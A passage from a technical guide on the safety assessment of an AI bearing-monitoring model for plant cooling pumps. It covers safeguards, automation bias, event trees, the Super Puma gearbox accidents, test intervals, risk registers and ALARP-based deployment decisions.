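Each monitor also needs a planned response. Adelard expects the usual response will be to hand the task to a person, because a conventional program that could take over would probably make the AI unnecessary. If the monitor rejects every score during a month of half-speed running, technicians will have to measure the vibration by hand for that month. The plant needs enough technicians with working meters and recent practice in taking these measurements.

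Adelard thinks monitors for a fully autonomous system could probably react only once the plant was already unsafe, because nobody could judge the AI's planned actions in advance. If conventional software can check a plan, for instance by running it in a simulation of the plant, the company can reject bad plans before they reach any equipment.

### Trips and physical limits

A conventional trip acts on the temperature without having to judge whether the AI is right, so it gives the same protection against a missed fault, a cyber-attack or a cause nobody thought of. The CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that limits enforced by conventional systems may let a company trust the wider architecture instead of the AI. A physical limit can be even simpler, since a metal stop that keeps a valve from closing completely needs no software.

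These safeguards have drawbacks. The trip acts only after the plant has lost cooling, and a shutdown interrupts production and puts demands on other equipment. Adelard adds that an AI system may cancel out its own benefit if it causes more unnecessary trips. Tight limits on an AI controller can also prevent the adjustments it was installed to make.

### Failures that safeguards share

Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 only if they are independent. Engineers often allow for common causes by estimating the share of failures that would disable both, called the beta factor (β). If p is the chance that one safeguard fails, then

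chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is about 0.0011, or once in 900 demands. That is almost eleven times the probability calculated for independent safeguards. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would hardly reduce this probability.

The most obvious common cause is a shared sensor, but shared training data is harder to notice. Suppose the plant buys a second model to check the first, and each misses 6 of the 60 recorded faults. If their errors were independent, both models would miss the same fault about 0.6 times on average. If they share five misses, the second model catches only one of the faults the first missed, perhaps because both were trained on records without electrical damage. Adelard suggests that developers could create some diversity by changing the order of the training data or using different parts of it. But the effect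 is unpredictable, each version needs its own tests, and varying the data this way does not correct wrong data or an incomplete requirement.

A common cause can also affect many sites. If 50 plants use the same bearing model and all switch to a grease unsuited to it, their bearings may start to fail in the same season. The plants would then compete for spares, and a delivery that normally takes a week could take a month.

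To look for common causes of failure, the team can trace each safeguard back to its sensors, power supply, network, software, suppliers and people. Anything that more than one safeguard depends on needs investigation. The team should switch off the shared item in a test and see which safeguards still work. People are included because a technician who has just seen a healthy score may take a less careful reading. Asking technicians to record their measurement before they look at the score would make the reading less dependent on it.

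### A year of alarms

Suppose a larger site uses the model on 200 machines and checks each one weekly, which makes 10,400 decisions a year. In 20 of them the machine has a real fault. The model detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy machines:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- false alarms: 0.01 × 10,380 ≈ 104
- share of alarms that are false: 104 ÷ 123 ≈ 85%

The planner gets two or three alarms a week, and most are false. If the false alarms occur at random, there is a 19% chance that ten alarms in a row will be false. Adelard warns that people may start to ignore an AI sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine.

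By contrast, only one of the roughly 10,277 healthy scores the model gives in the year is wrong. A planner who checked 20 healthy scores every week would have about a one in ten chance of including the wrong one over the year. Nobody can stay alert for long with so little to find, so asking the planner to "review the scores" is almost no protection against a missed detection. An independent alarm is better suited to catching one.

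A different alarm threshold would change both kinds of error. The last column of the table below assumes that the planner has time to investigate three alarms a week and chooses them at random when there are more.

| Threshold | Faults detected | Healthy machines flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false | Real faults found by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 519 | 96% | 6 |
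| Middle | 95% | 1% | 104 | 85% | 19 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 10 | 39% | 16 |

The low threshold gives the best detection rate but leads to the fewest repairs, because the planner investigates less than a third of the alarms. The team should therefore choose the threshold and the number of people who will respond together. A planner who investigated the worst scores first would probably do better than the results in the table.

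A cheap second check may help more than a new threshold. If a handheld measurement confirms 95% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, technicians will open about 18 faulty machines and five sound ones. These figures hold only if the two measurements err for different reasons. Most of the false alarms may also come from a few machines. If a loose sensor raises the same alarm every week, for example, repairing it would remove those alarms without causing technicians to miss more real faults.

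Too many alarms can also lead people to neglect the important ones. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, as they ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. The group whose alarms were not ranked by importance reacted more slowly than the others and used trial and error to find the critical alarm. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did. Trained operators might be more disciplined, but the result is a reason not to rely on telling people to ignore less important alarms.

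### When people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For the pumps, leaving a failing bearing alone because the model gave the pump a healthy score is an error of omission, and opening the wrong pump on the model's advice is an error of commission.

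Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
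|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used simulated advice with an error rate of 30%, so it can't be used to predict how often a planner would accept a bad bearing score, but it is strong evidence against assuming that an expert will notice an error.

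Explaining an AI's advice may not help people catch its errors. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without one. Stein describes the harm as more than three times the benefit. That is true only in comparison with the 2.9-point gain, but the harm was also much larger than the 4.4-point gain.

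Experiments closer to plant work also find both help and harm. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants in a simulated formaldehyde control room, some with AI advice and some without. The advice improved performance and reduced workload. The abstract also reports greater situational awareness, but the introduction warns of possible over-reliance and reduced awareness, so the study is weak evidence that these participants would have caught an AI error.

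People can also trust the AI too little. Many participants in a study by Amazu and colleagues preferred the written procedures on the screen and turned to the AI only when time was short. Some stopped using the AI altogether when it seemed to conflict with the procedures. An assessor who has read only about over-reliance could easily miss this problem.

Researchers disagree about how far laboratory findings apply to experienced operators. According to the "lumberjack effect" theory, more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when it fails. The theory comes from a meta-analysis that lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested it with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-off. *Absence of DOA Effect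 But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues) argued in reply that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. An assessor needs to know how operators perform in that condition, so evidence of good performance with working automation is not enough.

### Loss of manual skill

A person who can catch the AI's errors when it is installed may be unable to do so five years later. The technicians at the pump plant take a manual reading on each of the two pumps every month. If a manager cancels these readings, new technicians may never learn how a worn bearing sounds or feels. Stein makes a similar argument about safety reviewers, who could lose the ability to review documents by hand if AI does the routine checks. This is a prediction, and Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence because nuclear regulators have not yet used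 AI on a large scale.

Bye also asks whether people who have only ever monitored a system will be able to intervene. The plant should keep its technicians in practice without waiting for proof, because doing so takes little effort. It could continue some manual rounds and test technicians once a year on recordings of healthy and worn bearings. If their results decline, the assessor should give less credit to human review.

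### When human review helps

Training helps with some errors but not others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses made people check more and reduced their errors of omission, but it did not make them check the system's diagnoses more carefully or reduce their errors of commission. The plant should therefore let planners experience missed bearings in training and give them separate practice with wrong diagnoses.

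Making people answerable for the result also helps. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure alone did not give the same protection. Adding reviewers may help little, because teams in this research responded to unflagged problems no better than individuals did. One named planner who must record the evidence for leaving a bearing in service may be more useful than three people who each sign the same list.

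People may also perform better when they can see what automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports that this helped licensed crews in three full-scope nuclear simulator studies. Showing what a system is doing is different from explaining how a neural network produced its output. For the bearing model, the screen could show the age of the readings, the pump's speed and whether the training data included that speed.

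Maintenance engineers' extra time should help too, but only if they spend it looking at other evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people who verify more tend to make fewer errors of commission, although training and prompts to verify have had little success. It also describes people who looked at enough information to expose the error and still missed it. Requiring a handheld measurement is therefore safer than adding a checkbox labelled "I have checked the score".

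### Testing the people

Asking planners whether they would question a strange score does not show whether they actually would. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who shut one down when they received such an alert in a simulator.

The team could instead give planners and technicians 40 past cases with the model's scores, without telling them that ten of the scores are wrong. Some of the wrong scores should rate failing bearings as healthy. A comparable group should judge the same cases without the model, because a case that nobody can solve isn't evidence of automation bias. If people catch eight of the ten wrong scores, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the assessor needs more cases or should claim less. People may also be more alert during an exercise than during normal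 work.

The exercise should continue until somebody acts. A planner may recognise a bad score at once but wait two days for permission to stop the pump, or find that no technician is available. The team should time each step and repeat the exercise after the model has been in use for a year. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", randomly mixing good and bad AI advice to keep operators active. The pump plant could similarly mix good and bad scores using old records, but it should not place a false healthy score on a running pump, because someone might believe it.

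## Tracing a missed detection in predictive maintenance to a safety incident

Once the team has estimated how often the bearing model misses a fault and how often each safeguard fails, it can work out how a missed detection could end in harm, and how often. For the cooling-water pumps, the sequence would be:

1. A bearing in the duty pump starts to deteriorate.
2. The model scores it as healthy, or warns too late for the plant to get a spare.
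3. The planner sees a healthy score and postpones the next service.
4. The bearing seizes and the duty pump stops.
5. The standby pump has to start, and then run until technicians have repaired the duty pump.
6. If the standby pump fails, the process heats up and the trip has to shut it down.
7. If the trip fails too, the process overheats and may injure people or release dangerous material.

The third step is specific to predictive maintenance. If a service was due in May and a healthy score moves it to November, the AI has delayed work that might have prevented the failure. In the fifth step, the standby pump has to run alone for at least a week while a spare arrives. A test that only checks whether the pump starts does not show that it can run that long.

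### The time between a detectable defect and a failure

Whether a warning comes too late depends on how fast the defect grows. Maintenance engineers use the term P-F interval for the time from "potential failure", when a defect first becomes detectable, to "functional failure", when the equipment stops doing its job. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates measurably for 28 days before it seizes. Because a spare takes seven days to arrive, only a warning in the first 21 days is of any use. For a check that technicians repeat at regular intervals, the chance of catching the defect in time is

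chance = q × (D − R) ÷ T

where D is the P-F interval, R is the time the plant needs to respond, T is the time between checks, and q is the chance that a check recognises wear that is present. (If D − R is longer than T, at least one check always falls within the usable time, and the fraction counts as 1.) A monthly round that always recognises wear would catch 21 ÷ 30 = 70% of such defects and miss 30%.

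The bearing model scores the pumps every day, but its developers may delay warnings to limit false alarms. They might require seven low scores in a row before the planner gets a warning. If a bearing seizes 14 days after the wear appears, that leaves the seven days needed to get a spare. If the warning arrives on a Saturday and the planner doesn't read it until Monday, the spare will arrive after the bearing has seized.

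An assessor needs the miss rate per defect, not per daily score, because repeated misses of the same defect may not be independent. If the model missed a worn bearing at random on half of all days, it would miss it 21 days in a row only about once in two million cases. But if the bearing has a type of electrical damage that does not appear in the training records, the model will probably score it as healthy on all 21 days.

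A more sensitive sensor lengthens the P-F interval by finding wear earlier, while fast-growing damage shortens it. The plant should plan for the shortest interval it considers credible, because a plan based on the average would be too slow for many defects.

### Two helicopter gearboxes

One helicopter crashed in 2009 and another in 2016 after gearbox failures that condition monitoring did not prevent. Neither crash involved modern AI. The helicopters had vibration monitoring and magnetic chip detectors, which collect metal particles from the gearbox oil.

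A Super Puma helicopter registered as G-REDL lost its main rotor off Scotland on 1 April 2009, and all 16 people on board died. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of eight similar gears in the main rotor gearbox. On 24 March, the monitoring system had recorded 667 chip warnings, but nobody investigated them because the ground station raised no alert. The ground station leaves alerts off its summary screens if the helicopter's data card is not closed down correctly.

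The next day, 36 flying hours before the accident, engineers found a metal particle on a chip detector. They mistook it for silver or cadmium plating. They also asked the manufacturer for help, but the two sides misunderstood each other in conversations and emails. The manufacturer believed that the engineers had found small particles on a different detector and had already completed a maintenance task. As a result, nobody removed the part of the gearbox that held the cracked gear. About three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, the system logged the first of four more chip warnings, but that model of helicopter did not display them to the pilots. The vibration data available at the time showed no unusual trend in that part of the gearbox.

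The second helicopter, LN-OJF, was a later model of Super Puma. It lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway on 29 April 2016, and all 13 people on board died. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), the same kind of gear had broken. A crack had started at a microscopic pit in the gear's bearing surface and grown beneath the surface, releasing few particles. Neither the chip detectors nor the vibration monitoring gave any warning.

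LN-OJF had flown for 260 hours since technicians installed the gearbox, and the crack probably began and broke the gear within that time. Before the accident, technicians inspected the oil filters on these helicopters every 400 flight hours and the chip detectors every 50, so a crack could start and break the gear between two filter inspections. The manufacturer later cut both intervals to 10 hours, or about 26 inspections in 260 hours. But the AIBN noted that the inspection method and the detection system had not changed. More frequent inspections may not help if a crack releases almost no metal.

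Tests begun after the G-REDL accident found that the chip detectors caught only 12% of particles. *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accidents, adds that the oil cooler trapped about 44%. If each particle had an independent 12% chance of reaching a detector, the chance of catching at least one would be 92% for 20 particles but only 32% for three. A system can therefore reliably detect ordinary surface damage, which releases many particles, but often miss a crack that releases few.

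The amount of warning also varied widely for the same kind of gear. According to the AAIB, large quantities of metal debris accumulated over several weeks before an accident to an earlier Puma in 1980. G-REDL's engineers found one particle 36 flying hours before the failure, and LN-OJF's found nothing. An inspection schedule based on the 1980 accident would have been far too slow for the later two.

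For the pump plant, G-REDL may be the more useful comparison. Its equipment produced a warning, but the people who received it did not recognise what it meant, and a more sensitive model would not have solved that problem. When the team traces a missed detection, it should include warnings that reach nobody or that people explain away.

The two investigations also led to a disagreement about how much the industry should have learned from the first accident. The AIBN found that the manufacturer, Airbus Helicopters, and the European regulator, EASA, could have done more after 2009, because the G-REDL report had mentioned the possibility of a crack growing undetected below the surface. EASA replied in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway* that people should judge those actions by what was known at the time, since investigators had never recovered several pieces of the G-REDL gear.

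EASA's point has some merit. The G-REDL report described such a crack as the possible result of a material defect, which is not what happened to LN-OJF. But the manufacturer could also have learned from scrapped gears. Workshops rejected most of these gears before they reached their intended service life, and the AIBN found no sign that the manufacturer had cut open any of the rejected ones between the two accidents to look for hidden cracks. This is another reason for the pump plant to examine every bearing that technicians remove.

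Nothing on either helicopter could prevent the accident once a gear had broken. The AIBN doubted that anybody could design a monitoring system that gave enough warning, and recommended that EASA require gearboxes in which no internal failure is catastrophic. The pump plant is better protected because it has a standby pump and a trip, but their value depends on how well people maintain them.

### How less maintenance can cause more reactor trips

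The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that an AI can also make a protection system act more often. In their hypothetical example, an AI analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine to find jobs that the company could cut. If the company cuts too much, the turbine may shut down more often when there is no real danger, and each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip. The reactor's protection system would still work, but the regulators consider it a key principle not to put undue demands on such systems.

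Suppose that a reactor trips once every two years and that its protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. The protection system would then fail when needed 5 times in a million years. If reduced turbine maintenance leads to two reactor trips a year, it would fail 20 times in a million years, even though the system itself is unchanged.

A similar problem could arise with cooling pumps. *Scalable Risk-Informed Predictive Maintenance Strategy for Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (Agarwal, Manjunatha et al., 2022) describes a project to move the circulating-water pumps at two American nuclear plants from scheduled to predictive maintenance. These pumps are not classed as safety equipment, but losing one reduces a plant's output, and losing several can trip the whole unit.

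The researchers represent a plant as fully operational, running at reduced power or tripped, and calculate profit from the estimated probability of each state. In a calculation like this, a trip is lost income. A safety assessment also has to count it as a demand on the reactor's protection system, so a maintenance plan that maximises profit could still increase the risk.

Agarwal and colleagues also want the predictions to feed into the company's planning software, which would then issue work orders automatically. This would save time, but if the model missed a fault, there might be nobody in a position to ask why a pump had no work order.

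### An event tree for the pumps

An event tree starts with one event, such as a bearing defect, and divides at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. For the pumps, the team might use these invented figures:

- The duty pump develops a serious bearing defect 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
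- The model misses 0.05 of the defects.
- The monthly vibration rounds miss 0.3 of them.
- The standby pump fails in 0.02 of the cases where the plant needs it.
- The trip fails in 0.01 of the cases where the plant needs it.

Before the plant installs the AI, the tree has four outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians find the defect in time | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
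| The duty pump fails and the standby pump takes over | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.98 | 0.0294 |
| Both pumps fail and the trip shuts the process down | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.99 | 0.000594 |
| Both pumps and the trip fail, and the process overheats | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.000006 |

The process therefore overheats 6 times in a million years. The team can repeat the calculation for different ways of using the model. In the last row of the next table, the plant also defers maintenance on the standby pump because of good scores, and the pump then fails 20% of the time.

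| Arrangement | Duty pump failures a year | Demands on the trip in a million years | Overheating in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds without AI | 0.03 | 600 | 6 |
| AI and rounds | 0.0015 | 30 | 0.3 |
| AI replaces the rounds | 0.005 | 100 | 1 |
| AI replaces the rounds, and the plant defers standby maintenance | 0.005 | 1,000 | 10 |

Adding the model to the rounds cuts the risk by a factor of 20. If the plant then cancels the rounds, the risk more than triples but stays lower than it was without AI.

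The last arrangement is dangerous because it would look like a success. The duty pump would fail from bearing defects about once in 200 years, compared with once in 33 years before the AI. But the process would overheat 10 times in a million years instead of 6. Staff at the plant could not learn this from experience, since even the trip would be needed only about once in 1,000 years.

Neglecting the standby pump raises the risk further, because the duty pump can also stop for reasons unrelated to its bearings, such as a motor fault. If such faults stop it 0.05 times a year, they would lead to overheating another 10 times in a million years with a well-maintained standby pump, and another 100 times with a neglected one. The bearing model cannot prevent these faults, but bad advice about the standby pump makes each of them ten times as likely to end in overheating.

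The tree also leaves out false alarms. They need a separate tree, which would start with technicians opening a healthy duty pump while the plant depends on the standby pump.

### When the figures are not independent

Multiplying these figures is valid only if each one stays the same whatever happened earlier in the sequence. For example, the rounds must find 70% of the defects that the model misses, as well as 70% of defects in general. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the arrangement with both AI and rounds, which has an overheating rate of 0.3 per million years if all the failures are independent.

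| Assumption | What could break it | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The rounds are as good at finding defects that the model misses | Both methods rely on vibration, or technicians trust the healthy score (automation bias) | If the rounds miss 80% of these defects, 0.3 becomes 0.8 |
| The standby pump's condition does not depend on the duty pump's | Both pumps contain the same bad grease, or the model is wrong about both | If one duty pump failure in ten also disables the standby, 0.3 becomes 1.8 |
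| The trip works equally well after both pumps have failed | The same poor maintenance affects the pumps and the trip | If the trip then fails 10% of the time, 0.3 becomes 3 |

With all three changes, the figure rises to about 47 in a million years. The last two would also raise the figure for rounds alone, without AI, from 6 to about 354. The model would still reduce the risk, but by a factor of 7.5 instead of 20. The team should therefore account for shared causes when estimating the risk both with and without the AI.

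A rare cause that makes every safeguard fail can add more risk than the rest of the tree. If one bearing defect in 10,000 came with such a cause, it would add 10 cases of overheating in a million years. That is more than 30 times the original 0.3, and a more accurate model would not reduce it.

If the plant stops replacing its bearings every year, the average bearing will be older, and defects may also appear more often than 0.1 times a year. An event tree for the new routine should not simply reuse the old defect rate.

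### Longer intervals between tests

Standby pumps and trips are prone to latent failures, because they do nothing until the plant needs them. If a hidden failure is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, it will last for half of the interval on average. The average probability that the equipment fails when needed is therefore about

average failure probability = λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test can reveal and T is the interval between tests. Suppose a trip has one such failure per million hours. If technicians test it once a year, which is every 8,760 hours, the average failure probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044. If they test it every four years, the probability is 0.0175.

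Engineers use safety integrity levels to describe how reliable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the limits are:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
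| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Extending the interval from one year to four therefore lowers the trip from level 2 to level 1, even though the equipment is the same. It would also quadruple the frequency of overheating in the event tree. A low failure probability alone does not qualify a trip for a level, because each level also sets requirements for how engineers design and develop the function.

Predictive maintenance can accidentally lengthen test intervals. Suppose technicians can test the trip only when the whole plant stops for its yearly overhaul. If managers see good bearing scores and decide to overhaul the plant every four years instead, the trip will also go four years without a test. The bearing model can't show whether the trip still works, because it relies on the vibration of a running pump, and a trip on standby gives off no comparable signal.

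The same formula explains how the standby pump could get into such poor condition. Suppose technicians start it once a month, and its failure probability of 0.02 comes entirely from faults that develop between these tests. If they start it only every ten months, the formula gives 0.2. (The exact figure is about 0.18, because the formula is an approximation that works best for small probabilities.)

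The formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the yearly test of the trip finds only 90%, and the other 10% remain until technicians replace the trip after 12 years. The average failure probability is then

0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.0526 = 0.0092

which is only just within level 2. With a test every four years, it would be 0.021. The team should therefore ask what each test leaves out before it agrees to a longer interval.

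### Whether AI failure probabilities mean enough to use

Engineers disagree about whether a figure such as the model's miss rate of 0.05 belongs in an event tree. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a general case for such estimates, though they write about advanced general-purpose AI rather than equipment monitors. They argue that decisions about trade-offs need estimates as well as scenarios, and that estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture of the risk. They also argue that a measurement of what an AI can do is an input to a risk model, not its result. The pump example fits this view, since the same miss rate leads to overheating 0.3, 1 or 10 times in a million years, depending on what the plant does with the rounds and the standby pump.

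Shorthill and colleagues have worked on a reliability analysis for control systems that include machine learning, as part of a wider project to estimate the failure probabilities of digital systems in nuclear plants. They caution that their analyses demonstrate a method using limited design and test information and "do not fully reflect the reality of any specific digital control system".

The main objection is that a miss rate describes a learned model less reliably than a failure rate describes a relay. Relays of the same type fail more or less at random, so a rate from one plant is a reasonable guide to another, but a deterministic model's misses are not random. Suppose the bearing model catches all damage to the bearing rings and misses all damage from bad grease. Its miss rate is then the share of defects that come from grease, which might be 5% at one plant and 40% at another. Retraining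 could also change the rate suddenly, and a test with few recorded faults leaves a wide range of possible rates.

Defenders of these figures can reply that human inspection has the same weakness. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reports that nuclear companies and contractors drew up a mock safety case for an AI that would help find structural defects. Human inspectors now do this work with the support of modelling, and have about a 90% probability of detecting a defect. That figure must also depend on the mix of defects, yet engineers find it useful. The comparison is fair up to a point, but companies have watched people inspect equipment for decades and have much less experience of how a particular model fails.

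Estimates for ordinary machinery can also be badly wrong. Before the LN-OJF accident, the manufacturer's failure analysis for that helicopter described the gear breaking as "extremely improbable". It listed a warning as the means of detection without saying which warning, and it counted emergency procedures as protection. The AIBN noted that no emergency procedure would allow a safe landing if that part of the gearbox jammed. The manufacturer's main error was leaving out a way the gear could fail, which more accurate calculations would not have corrected. Any low probability estimate should be treated with caution if it relies on safeguards nobody has checked.

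The pump team can make the dispute matter less by working out how much the miss rate would have to change to alter a decision. The next table shows how many times in a million years a bearing defect would cause the process to overheat, if the other figures in the tree are right. That number is 6 for the rounds without AI.

| Share of defects the model misses | AI and rounds | AI replaces the rounds | AI replaces the rounds, and the plant defers standby maintenance |
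|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 6 | 60 |
| 100% | 6 | 20 | 200 |

If the plant keeps the rounds, even a model that misses every defect does not increase the risk, provided that technicians stay as careful as before and false alarms do no damage, so the team hardly needs to know the miss rate. If the model replaces the rounds, it must miss fewer than 30% of defects to avoid increasing the risk. The team could show that it meets this limit with a modest number of recorded failures.

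If the plant also defers maintenance on the standby pump, the model has to miss fewer than 3% of bearing defects to keep the risk from them at its old level. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the model on at least 99 independent defects without a miss. But the neglected standby pump would also have to cover for motor faults and other failures unrelated to the bearings. With the figures used earlier, these failures alone would lead to overheating 100 times in a million years, compared with 16 from all causes before the AI, so the team can reject this arrangement even if the model never misses a bearing defect.

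## Recording the risks and deciding whether to deploy

The team at the pump plant now has a hazard analysis, test results and an event tree, and somebody has to use them to decide whether to install the bearing model. A risk register makes this decision easier. It is a table in which each row describes one way the AI could contribute to harm and what the company has done about it. The table below compares a poor row and a better one for the same risk, the replacement sensor that halves the vibration readings.

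| Entry | Poor row | Better row |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Data quality | A replacement vibration sensor uses a different scale and nobody updates the conversion |
| Behaviour | The AI may be inaccurate | With half-size readings, the model warns at least a week ahead for 5 of 18 failed bearings, compared with all 18 when the readings are correct |
| Consequence | Medium | The planner leaves a worn bearing in service and the duty pump seizes. The process then depends on the standby pump for at least a week |
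| Safeguard | Human in the loop | Technicians check every new sensor against a known vibration. A fixed alarm with its own sensor backs up the model |
| Evidence | The supplier quotes 99% accuracy | In a replay of the 18 failures, the fixed alarm gave a week's warning for 10 of the 13 bearings that the model missed |
| Remaining uncertainty | Low | Three of the 18 failures got past both the model and the alarm. None of the 18 involved bad grease. Nobody has watched technicians carry out the sensor check |
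| Owner | Engineering | The maintenance manager, by name, who has the authority to stop the use of the scores |
| What reopens the assessment | Annual review | A new type of sensor, a new version of the model, different bearings or grease, the end of the monthly rounds, or a missed failure at another plant that uses the model |

The poor row would fit almost any AI system, so nobody could show that it was wrong, whereas a technician could disprove parts of the better row in an afternoon if they were wrong. The poor row also mistakenly treats "human in the loop" as a safeguard. The planner sees only the score and has no way of knowing that the readings behind it are half their true size.

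The better row shows that the work is unfinished. If three of 18 failures get past both the model and the alarm, the true share could be as high as 38% at 95% confidence. The sensor check would prevent the error altogether, but the team has no evidence yet that technicians do it properly, so the next step is to watch them change a sensor.

### Three claims that can justify deployment

In its report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard identifies three claims a company can make to justify using AI: the plant can tolerate the AI's failure, other parts of the system prevent the hazard, or the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI removes a greater risk. A company can rely on different claims for different hazards, so it helps to record in each row which claim applies.

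**The plant can tolerate the failure** if it stays safe whatever the AI's output is, even if nobody notices that the output is wrong. The evidence is a list of every output the AI can produce and how the plant would respond to each. Engineers can write such a list for a controller whose valve has a physical stop, but not for a language model that writes maintenance instructions.

Companies overstate this claim when they confuse a limit on the model's output with a limit on its effects. The bearing score always lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 for a failing bearing could still lead to a seized pump. The claim is much stronger if the plant keeps its monthly rounds, because the event tree suggests that even a model that misses every defect would not necessarily increase the risk.

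**Other parts of the system prevent the hazard.** The evidence is tests of the safeguards for detection, timing and shared causes of failure, run on the installed equipment with errors the AI actually makes.

When a risk register overstates safety, it is usually because it counts safeguards that nobody has tested, and a human reviewer is the easiest safeguard to list. Adelard warns that companies often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who is held responsible for errors that may be hard to identify. An assessor can ask the planner what information would reveal a wrong score. If the planner would need a handheld measurement, that measurement is the safeguard, and the register should record how often technicians take it.

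**The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI removes a greater one.** The company has to compare the risk with and without the AI on the same basis, including any danger in recovering from the AI's failures. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, however large the benefit. Adelard doubts that a company could justify an AI that is only slightly better on some inputs, particularly if it creates new hazards.

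People overstate this claim by treating "safer than before" as if it meant ALARP. British law expects a company to adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the pump plant wants to cancel the monthly rounds, which cost £1,000 a year, and that overheating would cause £50 million of harm. In the event tree, bearing defects lead to overheating once in a million years with the AI alone, and 0.3 times with the AI and the rounds. The benefit of the rounds is therefore

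(1 − 0.3) ÷ 1,000,000 × £50 million = £35 a year

The rounds cost almost 29 times as much as that, so the company might reasonably cancel them if all failures are independent, which is the assumption behind these figures. Including the shared causes from the event-tree analysis raises the frequencies to about 59 with the AI alone and 47 with both. The rounds are then worth about £600 a year, and a cost of £1,000 is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The case for cancelling them depends heavily on whether the pumps and the trip can fail from the same cause, which cannot be established by testing the model.

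### Options between yes and no

A company that cannot yet justify full use of the AI can run it alongside existing practice without acting on its output, which is often called shadow running. In a year, the bearing model would produce 730 daily scores for the two pumps. That is enough to find stalled data and estimate the false-alarm rate, but the company would learn little about missed detections, because the duty pump develops a serious bearing defect only once in ten years on average. Shadow running also doesn't show whether the planner would notice a wrong score, since the planner never sees the scores.

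Somebody outside the maintenance team should compare the scores with what technicians find, so that the scores do not influence the technicians. The company should decide beforehand what to do if a hidden score suggests that a bearing is about to fail. It could ask technicians to measure both pumps without telling them why, which would protect the plant and keep the trial valid.

A later stage could use the model as a second opinion. Adelard suggests that AI could alert an operator when its output differs from the operator's judgement, with the operator still making the final decision. At the pump plant, technicians would record their own judgement first and take another measurement if the model's score contradicted it. Adelard cautions that this arrangement, too, can erode people's skills.

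The company can also narrow the AI's task, for example by using the scores only when the pumps run at full speed and following the old routine at other times. Adelard points out that restricting AI to inputs that testers have already checked would remove much of its benefit, because its ability to extrapolate is a main reason for using it.

A manager might instead propose to continue the monthly inspection rounds for two years and then cancel them if the model has missed nothing. At an average of one defect every ten years, the duty pump has an 82% chance of having no defects in those two years, so even a model that detects nothing would probably pass.

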